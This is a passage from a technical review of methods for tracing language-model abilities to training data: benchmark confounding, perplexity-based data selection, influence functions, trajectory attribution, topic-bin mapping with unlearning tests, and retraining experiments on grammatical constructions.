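Newer models might instead have memorised leaked test questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that most developers publish no statistics on the overlap between training and test data, and outsiders can't measure it without access to the corpus. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could test for memorisation by changing the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, and newer models had no advantage under this method. When the team listed the answers with letters and asked for the right letter, as in MMLU, a large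 gap appeared between newer and older models. The gap on MMLU disappeared when the models no longer had to choose a letter. Memorised questions would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions, not more knowledgeable.

The causal conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the models received enough extra training that more would make no difference, so earlier practice no longer matters. The second is that the extra training acts like similar text seen during pretraining. The matching scores support the first assumption. The second is harder to check, although the team found that older models with extra training were almost indistinguishable from newer ones based on their compute and accuracy.

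The result is also less precise for mathematics. In a regression that separates practice at the task from other benefits of being a newer model, the estimated other benefits on GSM8K were zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real advantage of up to about 6 points.

On some benchmarks, practice at the task explains only part of the gap. The additional training reduced the gap by only 19% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 33% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The team suggests that its training data didn't suit these tests. MMLU-Pro offers ten possible answers, while most of the practice questions had four. When the team cut the test to four answers per question, the remaining gap was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant. Newer models may still have some other advantage here.

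Differences in how much model families have practised the test task can distort a regression across families. Every Pythia model scored near chance on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5, whose developers had included instruction data in pretraining, did much better than Pythia or Llama 2. After the same additional training, all three families scored about as well as their computation would predict. Liu and colleagues' table includes all three families but has no column for practice at the test task, so their regression can attribute the effect of practice to any feature that distinguishes Qwen from Pythia. For MMLU without worked examples in the prompt, their procedure selected layer normalisation, the activation function and the percentage of code.

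Practice at the task is a confounder when studying whether RMSNorm improves MMLU scores, but it is part of how a corpus containing questions and answers can improve them. It would be a mistake to attribute that improvement to the general quality of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raise the possibility of this mistake for DCLM-Baseline, a leading public corpus, because its developers used a post-training dataset as examples of good text when they filtered web pages.

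### Selecting data without knowing why it works

A developer who has to choose a corpus may not need an explanation. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, chose training data with the help of 90 public models whose corpora were often unknown. They measured each model's loss on text from tens of thousands of websites, and looked for sites where the models with lower loss also did better on a benchmark. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) Each website j gets the score

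γ_j = Σ sign(y_k − y_l) × (rank_j(x_k) − rank_j(x_l))

summed over all pairs of models k and l. Here y is a model's error rate on the benchmark and x is its loss on the website, with rank 1 for the lowest loss. Suppose models A, B and C have error rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. If their losses on a site have the ranks 1, 2 and 3, the site gets the highest possible score, and if the ranks are 3, 2 and 1, it gets the lowest. Using ranks prevents a few models with extreme losses from dominating the result.

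The team then took the highest-scoring websites until it had enough text, and trained a simple classifier to find similar pages. It trained new 160-million-parameter models on the selected data. These beat models trained on data from DSIR, a method that selects text with similar word sequences to a target, on all eight benchmarks. They roughly matched models trained on data selected by the classifier behind DCLM-Baseline. In later preregistered experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the team's method beat that classifier on average across 22 benchmarks when both started from lightly filtered web text. The results were close when both started from text that DCLM's developers had already filtered heavily.

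The correlations alone couldn't have established this, because a model's loss on a website is an effect of its training, like the web-like output that Liu and colleagues measured. Thrush and colleagues point out that nobody can learn from these public models how changing the training data would change the losses, because what the models were trained on is unknown. They get round this by proving that if a weighted sum of the losses determines benchmark performance, and none of the weights is negative, then sampling websites in proportion to the weights makes the training loss itself a guide to performance. A developer can then minimise that loss.

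The proof assumes that the relation between loss and performance stays the same when a developer lowers the loss by training on the selected sites, which may not be true. Strong models may have low loss on a physics forum because they understand physics, while a new model could lower its loss there by memorising common phrases. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from the new training runs. These runs justify using the method to select data in similar conditions, but don't show which property of the chosen websites made them useful. PreSelect, a method from 2025, has the same limitation. It applies a similar idea to individual documents, favouring those on which the losses of existing models best predict the models' benchmark scores.

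*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, May 2026) replaces ordinary loss with measurements on worked solutions to the test problems. A model reads a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and the researchers record how well it predicts each token. For example, they check whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most probable. A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to predict the next step in an expert's solution. Combining ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics.

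A weighted combination of these metrics ranked 18 reasoning models on benchmarks that the team had not used to choose the weights. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. However, each test ranked all 18 models, including the random 60% used to fit the weights, and the models came from only six families. The result is good evidence that the method works on new benchmarks, but weaker evidence that it would work on a new model family.

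Patel and colleagues also ranked 25 corpora from DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on different data. They tested 80 metrics, computed from very small models trained on each corpus, to predict which corpora would give the best results for a model with 1 billion parameters. The best metric ordered more than 85% of the pairs of corpora correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the computation needed to train the larger model. Predicting from the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as the metric to reach similar accuracy. The 85% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the team picked the best metric after seeing how all 80 had done.

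This ranking can guide a decision about data more directly than a regression on released models, because DataDecide trained a separate model on each corpus. The differences between the small models already reflect the effects of the data, and the metric only has to detect them early. The ranking supports choosing one whole corpus over another for a similar model, but it gives no reason to expect that adding more of any one ingredient of the higher-ranked corpus would help. Patel and colleagues note that their method does not require the metrics it selects to be interpretable.

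## Scores that trace behaviour to training documents

A data attribution score, unlike a word count or a percentage of code, is meant to estimate how a model's behaviour would change if its training data changed, usually by one document at a time. Researchers have checked such estimates by retraining models, and have found anything from near-perfect agreement to almost none.

### Leaving one document out

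Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of a document z directly, by training the model with and without z and calculating f(θ₋z) − f(θ). If f is the model's loss on a test question, a positive difference means the loss was higher without z, so z helped.

Nobody can test every document by retraining the model. Olmo 3's training corpus, Dolma 3, contains about 1.26 billion unique documents, so this would take over a billion pretraining runs. Differences between random seeds would also usually hide the effect of one document, so a researcher has to average over many runs or fix the starting parameters and the order of the data.

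### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining from the finished model alone. Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training documents, and suppose that training has found the parameters θ that minimise it. At a minimum, the slope of J is zero. Now give z a little extra weight by adding ε times its loss to J. The minimum moves by some small amount Δ, and at the new minimum the slope is zero again:

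HΔ + εg ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

Every document already has a weight of 1/N, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N. The parameters then move by (1/N)H⁻¹g, and the behaviour f changes by

f(θ₋z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹g

- g is the gradient of the loss on z, which is the direction in parameter space that raises this loss fastest. During training, z pulled the parameters the other way, and removing z releases that pull.
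- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply J curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull into a distance. Where J curves sharply, the other documents hold the parameters in place and they barely move.
- q is the gradient of f. The product of qᵀ and the movement is large if the parameters move in a direction that matters for the behaviour.
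- 1/N is the weight that z had in the average.

According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the correction for curvature favours influence on a specific concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

The formula is easy to check when θ is a mean. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the value of θ that minimises the average of (θ − z)²/2 is the mean, 4. For z = 10, the gradient g is 4 − 10 = −6. The curvature H is 1, and q is 1 because the quantity of interest is θ itself. The estimated effect of removing 10 is therefore ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. The mean of the other three numbers is 2, so the true effect is −2.

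The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all four numbers. Removing 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, and dividing −1.5 by the remaining ¾ gives exactly −2. One document among a billion usually contributes almost nothing to the curvature, so the error is small, but it can become large when a developer removes a tenth of the corpus.

### What the formula measures in a neural network

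The derivation assumes that one setting of the parameters is best and that training has reached it, but neither is true of a language model. Many settings fit the data equally well, and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) notes that H may then have no inverse, because the curvature is zero in some directions. The curvature can also be negative. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store.

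Researchers therefore replace H with G + λI. G, the Gauss–Newton matrix, is a related measure of curvature that is never negative for the usual training loss. The damping term λI adds λ, a small positive number, to the curvature in every direction. If λ is 0.01, a flat direction gets a curvature of 0.01, so the formula multiplies the pull in that direction by 100 instead of dividing it by zero.

With these changes, the formula no longer estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) showed that it instead approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This describes the model that results from adjusting the finished model to do slightly worse on z, with a penalty for changing its predictions on the training data or moving its parameters far. *Training Data Influence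 Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) compares this to fine-tuning the finished model rather than retraining from scratch. Earlier tests had found influence functions unreliable for neural networks. Bae and colleagues attribute this mainly to the comparison with leave-one-out retraining, and report that the formula estimates the response function accurately.

This makes the formula more trustworthy, but for a question that matters less here. If a model trained on a page of times tables early on and now predicts it perfectly, the page's gradient g is close to zero, and so is its score, even if the model couldn't have learned to multiply without that page. A score near zero can therefore mean either that a document never mattered or that the model has already learned everything in it.

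### Scores for a whole training run and for 100 steps

A newer method, MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), uses the whole training run rather than only the finished model. Training is a series of updates, and each update depends on the weights of the documents in its batch. MAGIC works backwards through these updates, using the chain rule of calculus to find how the final loss would respond to a small change in any document's weight. The derivative is exact for that one run. But removing a document changes its weight from 1 to 0, and a derivative describes only the first tiny part of that change. Only retraining can establish whether the derivative predicts the effect of removal.

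The usual check is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. A researcher removes a random subset of the data, retrains, and records how the loss changes. The predicted change comes from adding up the scores of the removed documents. After M subsets,

LDS = rank correlation of (predicted₁, …, predicted_M) with (observed₁, …, observed_M)

An LDS of 1 means that the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and random scores would get 0 on average. Only the order counts, so correctly ordered predictions would still get 1 if they were all ten times too large.

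Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, used this check on small models while they learned arithmetic. The models had 86 million or 152 million parameters and trained from scratch on half web text and half artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four data families: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures in words, and traces of computer code. The training data included problems that require multiplying and then adding, but none that require adding and then multiplying. On a test of 200 problems of the second kind, models trained without arithmetic solved none, and the larger model trained on the mixture solved all of them.

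Scoring the whole run failed. As MAGIC worked backwards through the smaller model's 30,518 steps, the quantity it carries from step to step grew by 0.4 to 0.5% each time. Even at 0.4%, growth over the whole run is a factor of about 10⁵³, and the usual number formats can't hold values above about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Lee and colleagues then capped the growing quantity, which made every score finite, but the scores were still inaccurate.

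| Steps scored | Model | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run, with the cap | 86 million | 0.17 and 0.22 (two seeds) |
| 400 | 86 million | −0.08 |
| 200 | 86 million | 0.28 |
| 100 | 86 million | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 100 (four windows) | 152 million | 0.86 to 0.99 |

Each whole-run figure rests on only 12 retrained subsets, so an LDS of 0.2 can't be distinguished from zero or from a moderate correlation, but it is clearly lower than the figures for the short windows. Each of the larger model's windows used eight test questions and 48 subsets, each with 1% of the data removed. The windows covered the period before the skill appeared, its first appearance, its growth, and a point where the model already solved 174 problems. The number of steps isn't the only factor, because small batches also lowered the LDS and the larger model's windows used bigger ones.

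The scores in the short windows correctly predicted the effects of removing blocks of text from the original run, but they applied only to that run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks again after changing only the batch size, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) or the damping. The new rankings correlated with the old ones at between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better. Whether a block helps seems to depend on the exact state of the model when it trains on that block. A developer who put the highest-scoring blocks into the next model's corpus would therefore be choosing almost at random.

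### Patterns that recur across runs

The four data families gave more stable results. When the skill first appeared in the larger model, the share of worked examples in the most helpful 5% of blocks was 2.6 times their share of the whole corpus. For isolated facts the ratio was 2.1, and for web text it was less than 0.2. The same two families ranked highest under other seeds and settings.

Worked examples were also overrepresented among the most harmful 5% of blocks, by nearly as much. Some lowered the test loss and others raised it, and the average effect was close to zero. Their overrepresentation therefore shows that the loss was sensitive to these blocks, not that they helped overall.

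To measure that, Lee and colleagues went back to the checkpoint where the skill first appeared, removed a whole family from the data, and trained for eight passes over the remaining data. For comparison, they removed the same number of blocks at random. They used three seeds for each condition.

| Blocks removed | Problems solved (of 200) | Share of most helpful 5%, relative to corpus share |
|---|---|---|
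| Random blocks | 148 | – |
| Worked examples | 0 | 2.64 |
| Isolated facts | 126 | 2.14 |
| Code traces | 139 | 1.39 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 | 1.21 |
| Web text | 163 | 0.16 |

Removing worked examples reduced the test score to 0. This could mean that the model can't do two operations in a row, or that it no longer handles the test's format, since worked examples are the only family written in that format. Format matters a great deal to these models, which solved up to 99% of another set of problems written as formulas but at most 2% of the same problems written in ordinary English. The result for isolated facts is easier to interpret, because they contain neither the test's format nor its chained operations, and the model still solved 22 fewer problems without them.

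Even that harm may come partly from the changed mixture. Removing any arithmetic family lowered the share of arithmetic from 50% to 43%, while random removal left it at 50%. Removing web text raised it to 57%, which could explain why those models did better. It is therefore safest to compare the four arithmetic families with each other. Ranking them by the effect of removal gives the same order as ranking them by their share of the most helpful blocks, but two rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24.

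A score for a short window also leaves out the effect of any training before it. Lee and colleagues pretrained one model on code and another on web text, neither containing arithmetic, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code then solved 130 problems, and the other solved 26. The scores were accurate for windows in both arithmetic phases, with an LDS above 0.99, but they cover only the arithmetic data, so they cannot measure how much the code pretraining helped.

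### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the causes of such failures in methods that follow the training run. The older of these methods estimate the effect of leaving z out of the update at step s as

η qᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{s+1}) g

Here T is the last step and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Leaving out z shifts the parameters by ηg. Each later step then shrinks, stretches or rotates that shift, depending on the curvature H at that step.

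The formula assumes stochastic gradient descent, in which every update is η times the gradient. Developers nearly always use AdamW, an optimiser that averages gradients over past steps and rescales the update for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared the scores from both formulas with the true effects, which they measured by retraining. For GPT-2 on text from Wikipedia, the rank correlation was 0.37 with the original formula and 0.73 with the AdamW version at the highest learning rate they tried. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate.

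Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of removal as linear. This error grows with the learning rate, because each step departs further from the linear estimate, and with the number of steps left, because the departures add up. At a learning rate 12 times higher, the corrected correlation for the Llama model was only 0.28. MAGIC already follows the optimiser that the developer used, so this growing error plausibly explains why its scores fail over long runs. It also suggests that attribution works best for short fine-tuning with small updates, and worst for pretraining from scratch.

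Retraining is often too expensive, so researchers may check one attribution method against another instead. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, similarity according to a separate text-embedding model, or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately on how to rank the training data. Methods of different types agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task but hardly on the model. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that different types have nevertheless done about equally well in applications because they often agree on which of two documents matters more, even when their full rankings differ.

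Agreement between methods would not prove that they are accurate, since two methods can share an error. A sensible-looking result does not prove accuracy either. Lee and colleagues also tried a simple method that multiplies each block's gradient by the gradient of the test loss at a single checkpoint. It put arithmetic among the helpful blocks and web text among the harmful ones, which looks sensible, but its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21.

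### Two copies of one page

Even perfect scores for single documents can't simply be added up, as the earlier case of two pages with the same fact showed. The error is easy to calculate for two copies of one page, either of which is enough for the model to acquire an ability. Let a be 1 if the first copy is in the corpus and 0 if it isn't, and let b do the same for the second. The ability is then

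f = a + b − ab

Removing either copy leaves f at 1, so both scores are zero, even though removing both lowers f to 0. An exact derivative fails in the same way, because the slope of f with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero as long as the other copy is there.

The opposite error occurs when the model needs both pages, for instance because each gives half of a method. Then f = ab, and the model loses the whole ability if either page is removed, so each page scores 1. The scores add up to 2, even though the whole ability counts as only 1.

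Shapley values would give each duplicate a score of ½, and the two scores add up to the full ability. But a developer would then expect deleting one copy to remove half the ability, when it would remove none. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe group influence functions with higher-order terms, which can represent an interaction like −ab. These are hard to apply when a fact may appear in 10,000 documents, because the documents form about 50 million pairs and the ability may disappear only when nearly all the documents are removed.

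A high LDS does not rule the problem out, because the subsets are random. If each subset contains 1% of the blocks, a given subset has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing both copies of a page. With 48 subsets, as in the windows Lee and colleagues tested, the check would almost certainly never remove both copies. The scores could pass the check and still fail badly for a developer who wants to delete everything on one subject.

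### Influential documents that don't state the fact

People often want attribution to find a document that supports what the model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does something like this for Ai2's models. It searches trillions of training tokens in real time for passages that match the model's output word for word. A match can help a user check a claim, but the model might have written the same sentence without training on that passage.

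A document can influence an answer without containing it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, an attribution method efficient enough to score every passage in a pretraining corpus. It takes the gradients of the loss on a training passage and on a question with its answer, corrects both for curvature, compresses them, and scales them to the same length. The score is their dot product, which is high if they point the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions. Because of the scaling, the score measures how well the directions match and no longer estimates the size of the effect.

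The team trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on C4, divided into 365 million passages, and traced the models' answers to factual questions back to those passages. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. But TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more when the team trained the model on them for one more step. Many of these passages stated the fact, but others seemed to strengthen a general expectation. For example, a page about other poets from Florence that doesn't mention Dante might still make "Florence" a more likely answer to a question about his birthplace. In larger models, the influential passages more often stated the fact.

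The gap between influence and support seems to be wider for reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) scored a sample of pretraining documents by their influence on a model's answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems. The most influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions, but usually not the answers to the mathematical problems. For the mathematical problems, they tended to show a procedure, such as a formula or code, for solving problems of the same type. A document's influence on one mathematical problem also tended to be similar to its influence on others of the same type, whereas the influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to another.

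We would expect this if models learn methods from the corpus instead of looking up stored answers. It also fits the effect of removing isolated arithmetic facts, none of which contained a test problem. But problems of one type also share wording and layout, so a document with a similar layout could influence the answers to all of them without teaching the method.

### Sorting the documents into 576 bins

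A developer can't tell from a list of high-scoring documents what kind of text to collect. Researchers usually read the top documents and describe what they have in common. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead set the categories before looking at any scores. Ai2's report about dialogue-rich writing and social reasoning is based on this work.

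The team studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. An existing classifier, WebOrganizer, sorted the web pages and PDFs in Dolma 3 into 24 topics, such as literature or health, and 24 formats, such as news articles or tutorials. Together these give 576 bins. The bins differ enormously in size, so the team sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, about 5.7 million in all. It scored them with TrackStar for four multiple-choice benchmarks:

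| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | MMLU Social Sciences |
| Science and technology | ARC-Challenge | MMLU STEM |

The team then averaged the scores in each bin and standardized each benchmark's averages. They computed the documents' gradients with the base model and the questions' gradients with the post-trained version. The whole project took the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

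SocialIQA's scores across the 576 bins had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other three benchmarks, whose correlations with one another were between 0.53 and 0.86. (The paper also gives 0.76 as the lower end of the second range, but that doesn't fit its summary statistic.) Documentation, which includes manuals and source code, had the highest average score of any format for the other three, while customer support had the highest for SocialIQA. SocialIQA's top bin by a wide margin was literature in the customer support format, at 16 standard deviations above the mean. The same bin had a negative score for each of the other three benchmarks.

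The label "customer support" is misleading here, because the documents in this bin are mostly short questions and answers like those book clubs use. They average 245 words and often use "I" and "you". A reader who saw only the labels might conclude that troubleshooting guides teach social reasoning.

The averages are also a poor guide to how much a bin contributed in total. The literature and customer support bin has about 34,000 documents in the whole corpus, compared with 44 million academic papers on science and technology. Sampling equal numbers from each bin makes sense for comparing types of document, but a bin with a very high average and almost no text may have contributed little to what the model learned.

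### Testing the scores by unlearning

Matlin and colleagues tested whether the high-scoring documents mattered by unlearning them. Unlearning is further training that raises the model's loss on chosen documents while keeping its loss low on others. For each of the 24 topics, the team unlearned the 200 documents with the highest scores for a benchmark and, separately, randomly chosen documents from the same topic. They repeated both with three seeds. The differences below are in percentage points of accuracy, and a positive difference means that unlearning the high-scoring documents lowered accuracy more.

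| Benchmark | Median difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | +0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | +0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

For SocialIQA, making the model forget the documents picked out by the scores did more harm than making it forget random documents on the same topic. The p-value was 0.00001 when the 72 pairs of runs were treated as independent. When the team first averaged the three seeds for each topic, it was 0.022, which is still significant but much weaker. The scores were of little or no use for the other three benchmarks, and on ARC-Challenge, forgetting the random documents did slightly more damage.

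It is unclear whether the two sets of documents were the same size. The paper describes them as equal, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, lists 1,000 documents for the random sets. If the random sets were five times larger, one might expect forgetting them to do more damage, which would make the SocialIQA result more impressive. But each run continued until the model had forgotten its documents to a fixed degree, so the number of documents isn't a simple measure of how much the model lost.

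The test is also not fully independent of the scores, because both depend on the documents' gradients. A document gets a high score if its gradient points in the same direction as the benchmark's. Unlearning such a document moves the parameters in the direction that raises its loss, so a small step should also raise the loss on the benchmark. We should therefore expect some extra damage whenever TrackStar measures this alignment correctly, even if the model learned its social reasoning from other text. Retraining without the documents would be a more independent test.

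Most importantly, the comparison holds the topic fixed, so it can show that the scores distinguish between documents about literature, but not that literature matters more than, say, industry. The evidence on topics comes from separate runs, in which the team unlearned 2,000 documents from one topic at a time. On average across the four benchmarks, unlearning documents on education and jobs did the most damage, not literature. Unlearning random documents from the whole corpus did about as much damage as unlearning a typical topic, or more, so these runs give little support to the map of bins.

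Unlearning and attribution gave conflicting results on one further test. Matlin and colleagues used parts of ToMBench, which tests whether a model understands hints, social blunders and people's reasons for what they say. Unlearning documents about social life lowered accuracy by 24 points more than a control did, while unlearning science documents had almost no effect. But social life had only a middling attribution score, and across the 24 topics the correlation between attribution score and lost accuracy was about zero. The team bases its claim about this test on the unlearning alone.

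### What a topic label proves

Matlin and colleagues' result is strongest for SocialIQA, and extending it to social reasoning in general requires other tests. The team scored the corpus for a range of other social tests, including negotiation, pragmatics and moral judgement. The book-club bin scored positive for all six tests that the team considered most reliable, but so did documentation about politics and documentation about health. Most of the bins that scored highly across the social tests were manuals, legal notices and academic papers, which also scored highly for ARC-Challenge and MMLU STEM. Matlin and colleagues conclude that these bins are broadly useful rather than specifically social. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), a later version of the work, counts ten conversational bins and ten that resemble documentation even among SocialIQA's own top 20.

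In the scheme of five claims, a bin's label is only a hypothesis about why its documents scored highly. The book-club pages may have scored highly because they discuss characters and their motives, which would be the interesting explanation. They are also short, use many pronouns, and consist of questions with answers, as SocialIQA does, and they may come from a few websites with a common template. TrackStar compares gradients, and any of these features could make a page's gradient resemble that of a SocialIQA question. Schoenegger and Roth found that shared words and quirks of the prompt partly explained why different attribution methods agreed.

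A developer could test whether the content matters by rewriting the documents. They might turn the book-club questions into continuous prose that keeps the characters and motives, and write new questions and answers about plumbing in the original style. If the prose still scored high and the plumbing questions scored low, the content would be the better explanation. The experiment would only explain the scores, and the developer would have to train on each version to learn whether it improves social reasoning.

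Scores based on a single test question may favour documents that merely look like the question. *Concept Influence* (2026) therefore replaces q, the gradient for a test question, with the gradient for a concept. The concept is a direction in the model's activations, such as one that a probe uses to tell polite text from rude text. A document scores highly if training on it would push the activations further in that direction. The paper finds that scores that use the probe directly take less compute and perform about as well.

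A developer could combine the readable document labels of Matlin and colleagues with Concept Influence, which labels the behaviour. But a probe labelled "politeness" may instead detect the words "please" and "thank you". Documents containing these words would then score highest, and a developer who relied on the label would again attribute the model's behaviour to a property that it doesn't depend on.

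## Retraining with the data changed

The most direct way to find out whether some text gives a model an ability is to change that text, train the model again and compare the results. In the invented multiplication example, frequency predicted accuracy only because common numbers were also easy. A researcher who sets the frequencies breaks that link, because adding text that contains 83 doesn't make 83 easier to multiply by. If the new model is more accurate on 83, the reason must be the added text, something else that changed along with it, or luck. Most of the work in designing these experiments goes into ruling out the last two.

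### What has to stay the same

Two models trained on the same corpus with different seeds get different scores. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model three times on each of 25 corpora. On most benchmarks, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 percentage points for some corpora. With that much noise, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8 points, so a model retrained without some text could easily score 3 points lower by chance. Averaging over three runs with the text and three without it reduces the standard error to 1.6 points.

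Giving both models the same starting parameters and document order reduces the noise further but doesn't remove it. Once a document is missing, the later batches contain slightly different text, and small differences between the runs can grow.

Deleting text also leaves less to train on. If training stops when the text runs out, the model makes fewer updates, which is why Kandpal and colleagues' deletion of 30% of C4 didn't give a clean estimate. If training continues for the original number of steps, it repeats the remaining text more often. The usual remedy is to train a control model in the same way, but with the same amount of other text deleted. The difference between the two models then depends on which text was deleted rather than how much.

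### The mixture problem

Removing text from one source changes the proportions of all the others. Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, half of them web text and half arithmetic, and a developer deletes a fifth of the web text. That leaves 40 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of arithmetic, so the share of arithmetic rises from 50% to 55.6% (50/90). The developer must also decide what to do about the missing 10 billion tokens.

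| What the developer does | Web text seen (billion tokens) | Arithmetic seen (billion tokens) | Share of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on what is left | 40 | 50 | 55.6% |
| Repeats some of everything that is left | 44.4 | 55.6 | 55.6% |
| Adds other web text | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Suppose the developer replaces the deleted pages by repeating some of all the remaining text, and the model's arithmetic score rises by 3 points. The developer can't tell from the score whether the deleted pages were harming the model's arithmetic or the model benefited from 11% more training on arithmetic. Adding other web text instead keeps the proportions equal, but then the result depends on the new pages as well as the deleted ones.

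The developer can separate the two explanations by training a control model on the same data with a random fifth of the web text removed. Arithmetic's share of the training data also rises to 55.6% for this model, so if its score goes up by 3 points too, the gain didn't depend on which pages the developer deleted.

This works for a question about particular pages, but it can't measure the effect of web text in general, because that effect depends on what replaces the text. The same problem arose with Liu and colleagues' percentages of code and with the families of arithmetic data that Lee and colleagues removed.

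### Sentences that lack the construction

Grammar suits removal experiments because a program can find most occurrences of a construction in a corpus. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed the sentences containing a construction, retrained, and found that models could usually still learn it, so the models must have learned it from other sentences. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to look for those sentences, then tested their effect by retraining.

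Dai and colleagues studied 15 constructions from BLiMP, a benchmark of pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical. For example, "Only Bill would ever complain" is grammatical, but "Even Bill would ever complain" is not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They trained five transformers with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia. The five models started from different random parameters but saw the data in the same order.

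For each pair, they calculated the margin by which a model preferred the grammatical sentence:

m = log p(grammatical) − log p(ungrammatical)

They then estimated how much each training sentence influenced the loss −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function. This loss is large for pairs that the model gets wrong or gets right only by a small margin. They used handwritten rules to exclude sentences that contained the construction. From the rest, they deleted the 60,000 with the highest influence scores, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained a new model with the same starting parameters and data order.

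Other models were instead trained without 60,000 random sentences that matched the influential ones in length and average word frequency. Another group was trained without the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs, according to the search formula BM25. Every model was then tested on new pairs that had not been used in the scoring. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models, in percent, for six of the constructions.

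| Construction | Full corpus | Random sentences removed | Similar vocabulary removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "those horses", not "that horses" | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Regular and irregular plurals with verbs | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| "Carlos said that Lori helped him", not "himself" | 77.4 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 61.7 |
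| "Only … ever", not "Even … ever" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 constructions and all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences with similar vocabulary had much less effect, and for 13 of the 15 constructions accuracy was within 2 points of the level after random removal.

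Removing the sentences chosen for one construction lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that construction and 0.3 points on the others. The scores had therefore identified sentences that mattered mainly for that construction, rather than sentences that are useful for everything.

Matching features can therefore be a poor way to find the source of an ability. The obvious features here are the construction itself and the words in the test, and neither finds most of the text that mattered. When Dai and colleagues ranked all the training sentences, including those their rules later excluded, the construction appeared in a median of only 5.7% of the top 60,000. For five constructions that were common enough, the team also tried deleting 60,000 sentences that contained the construction, which did less damage than deleting the influential sentences without it. The comparison isn't quite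 fair, since the sentences with the construction were a random sample and the others were the highest-scoring ones available.

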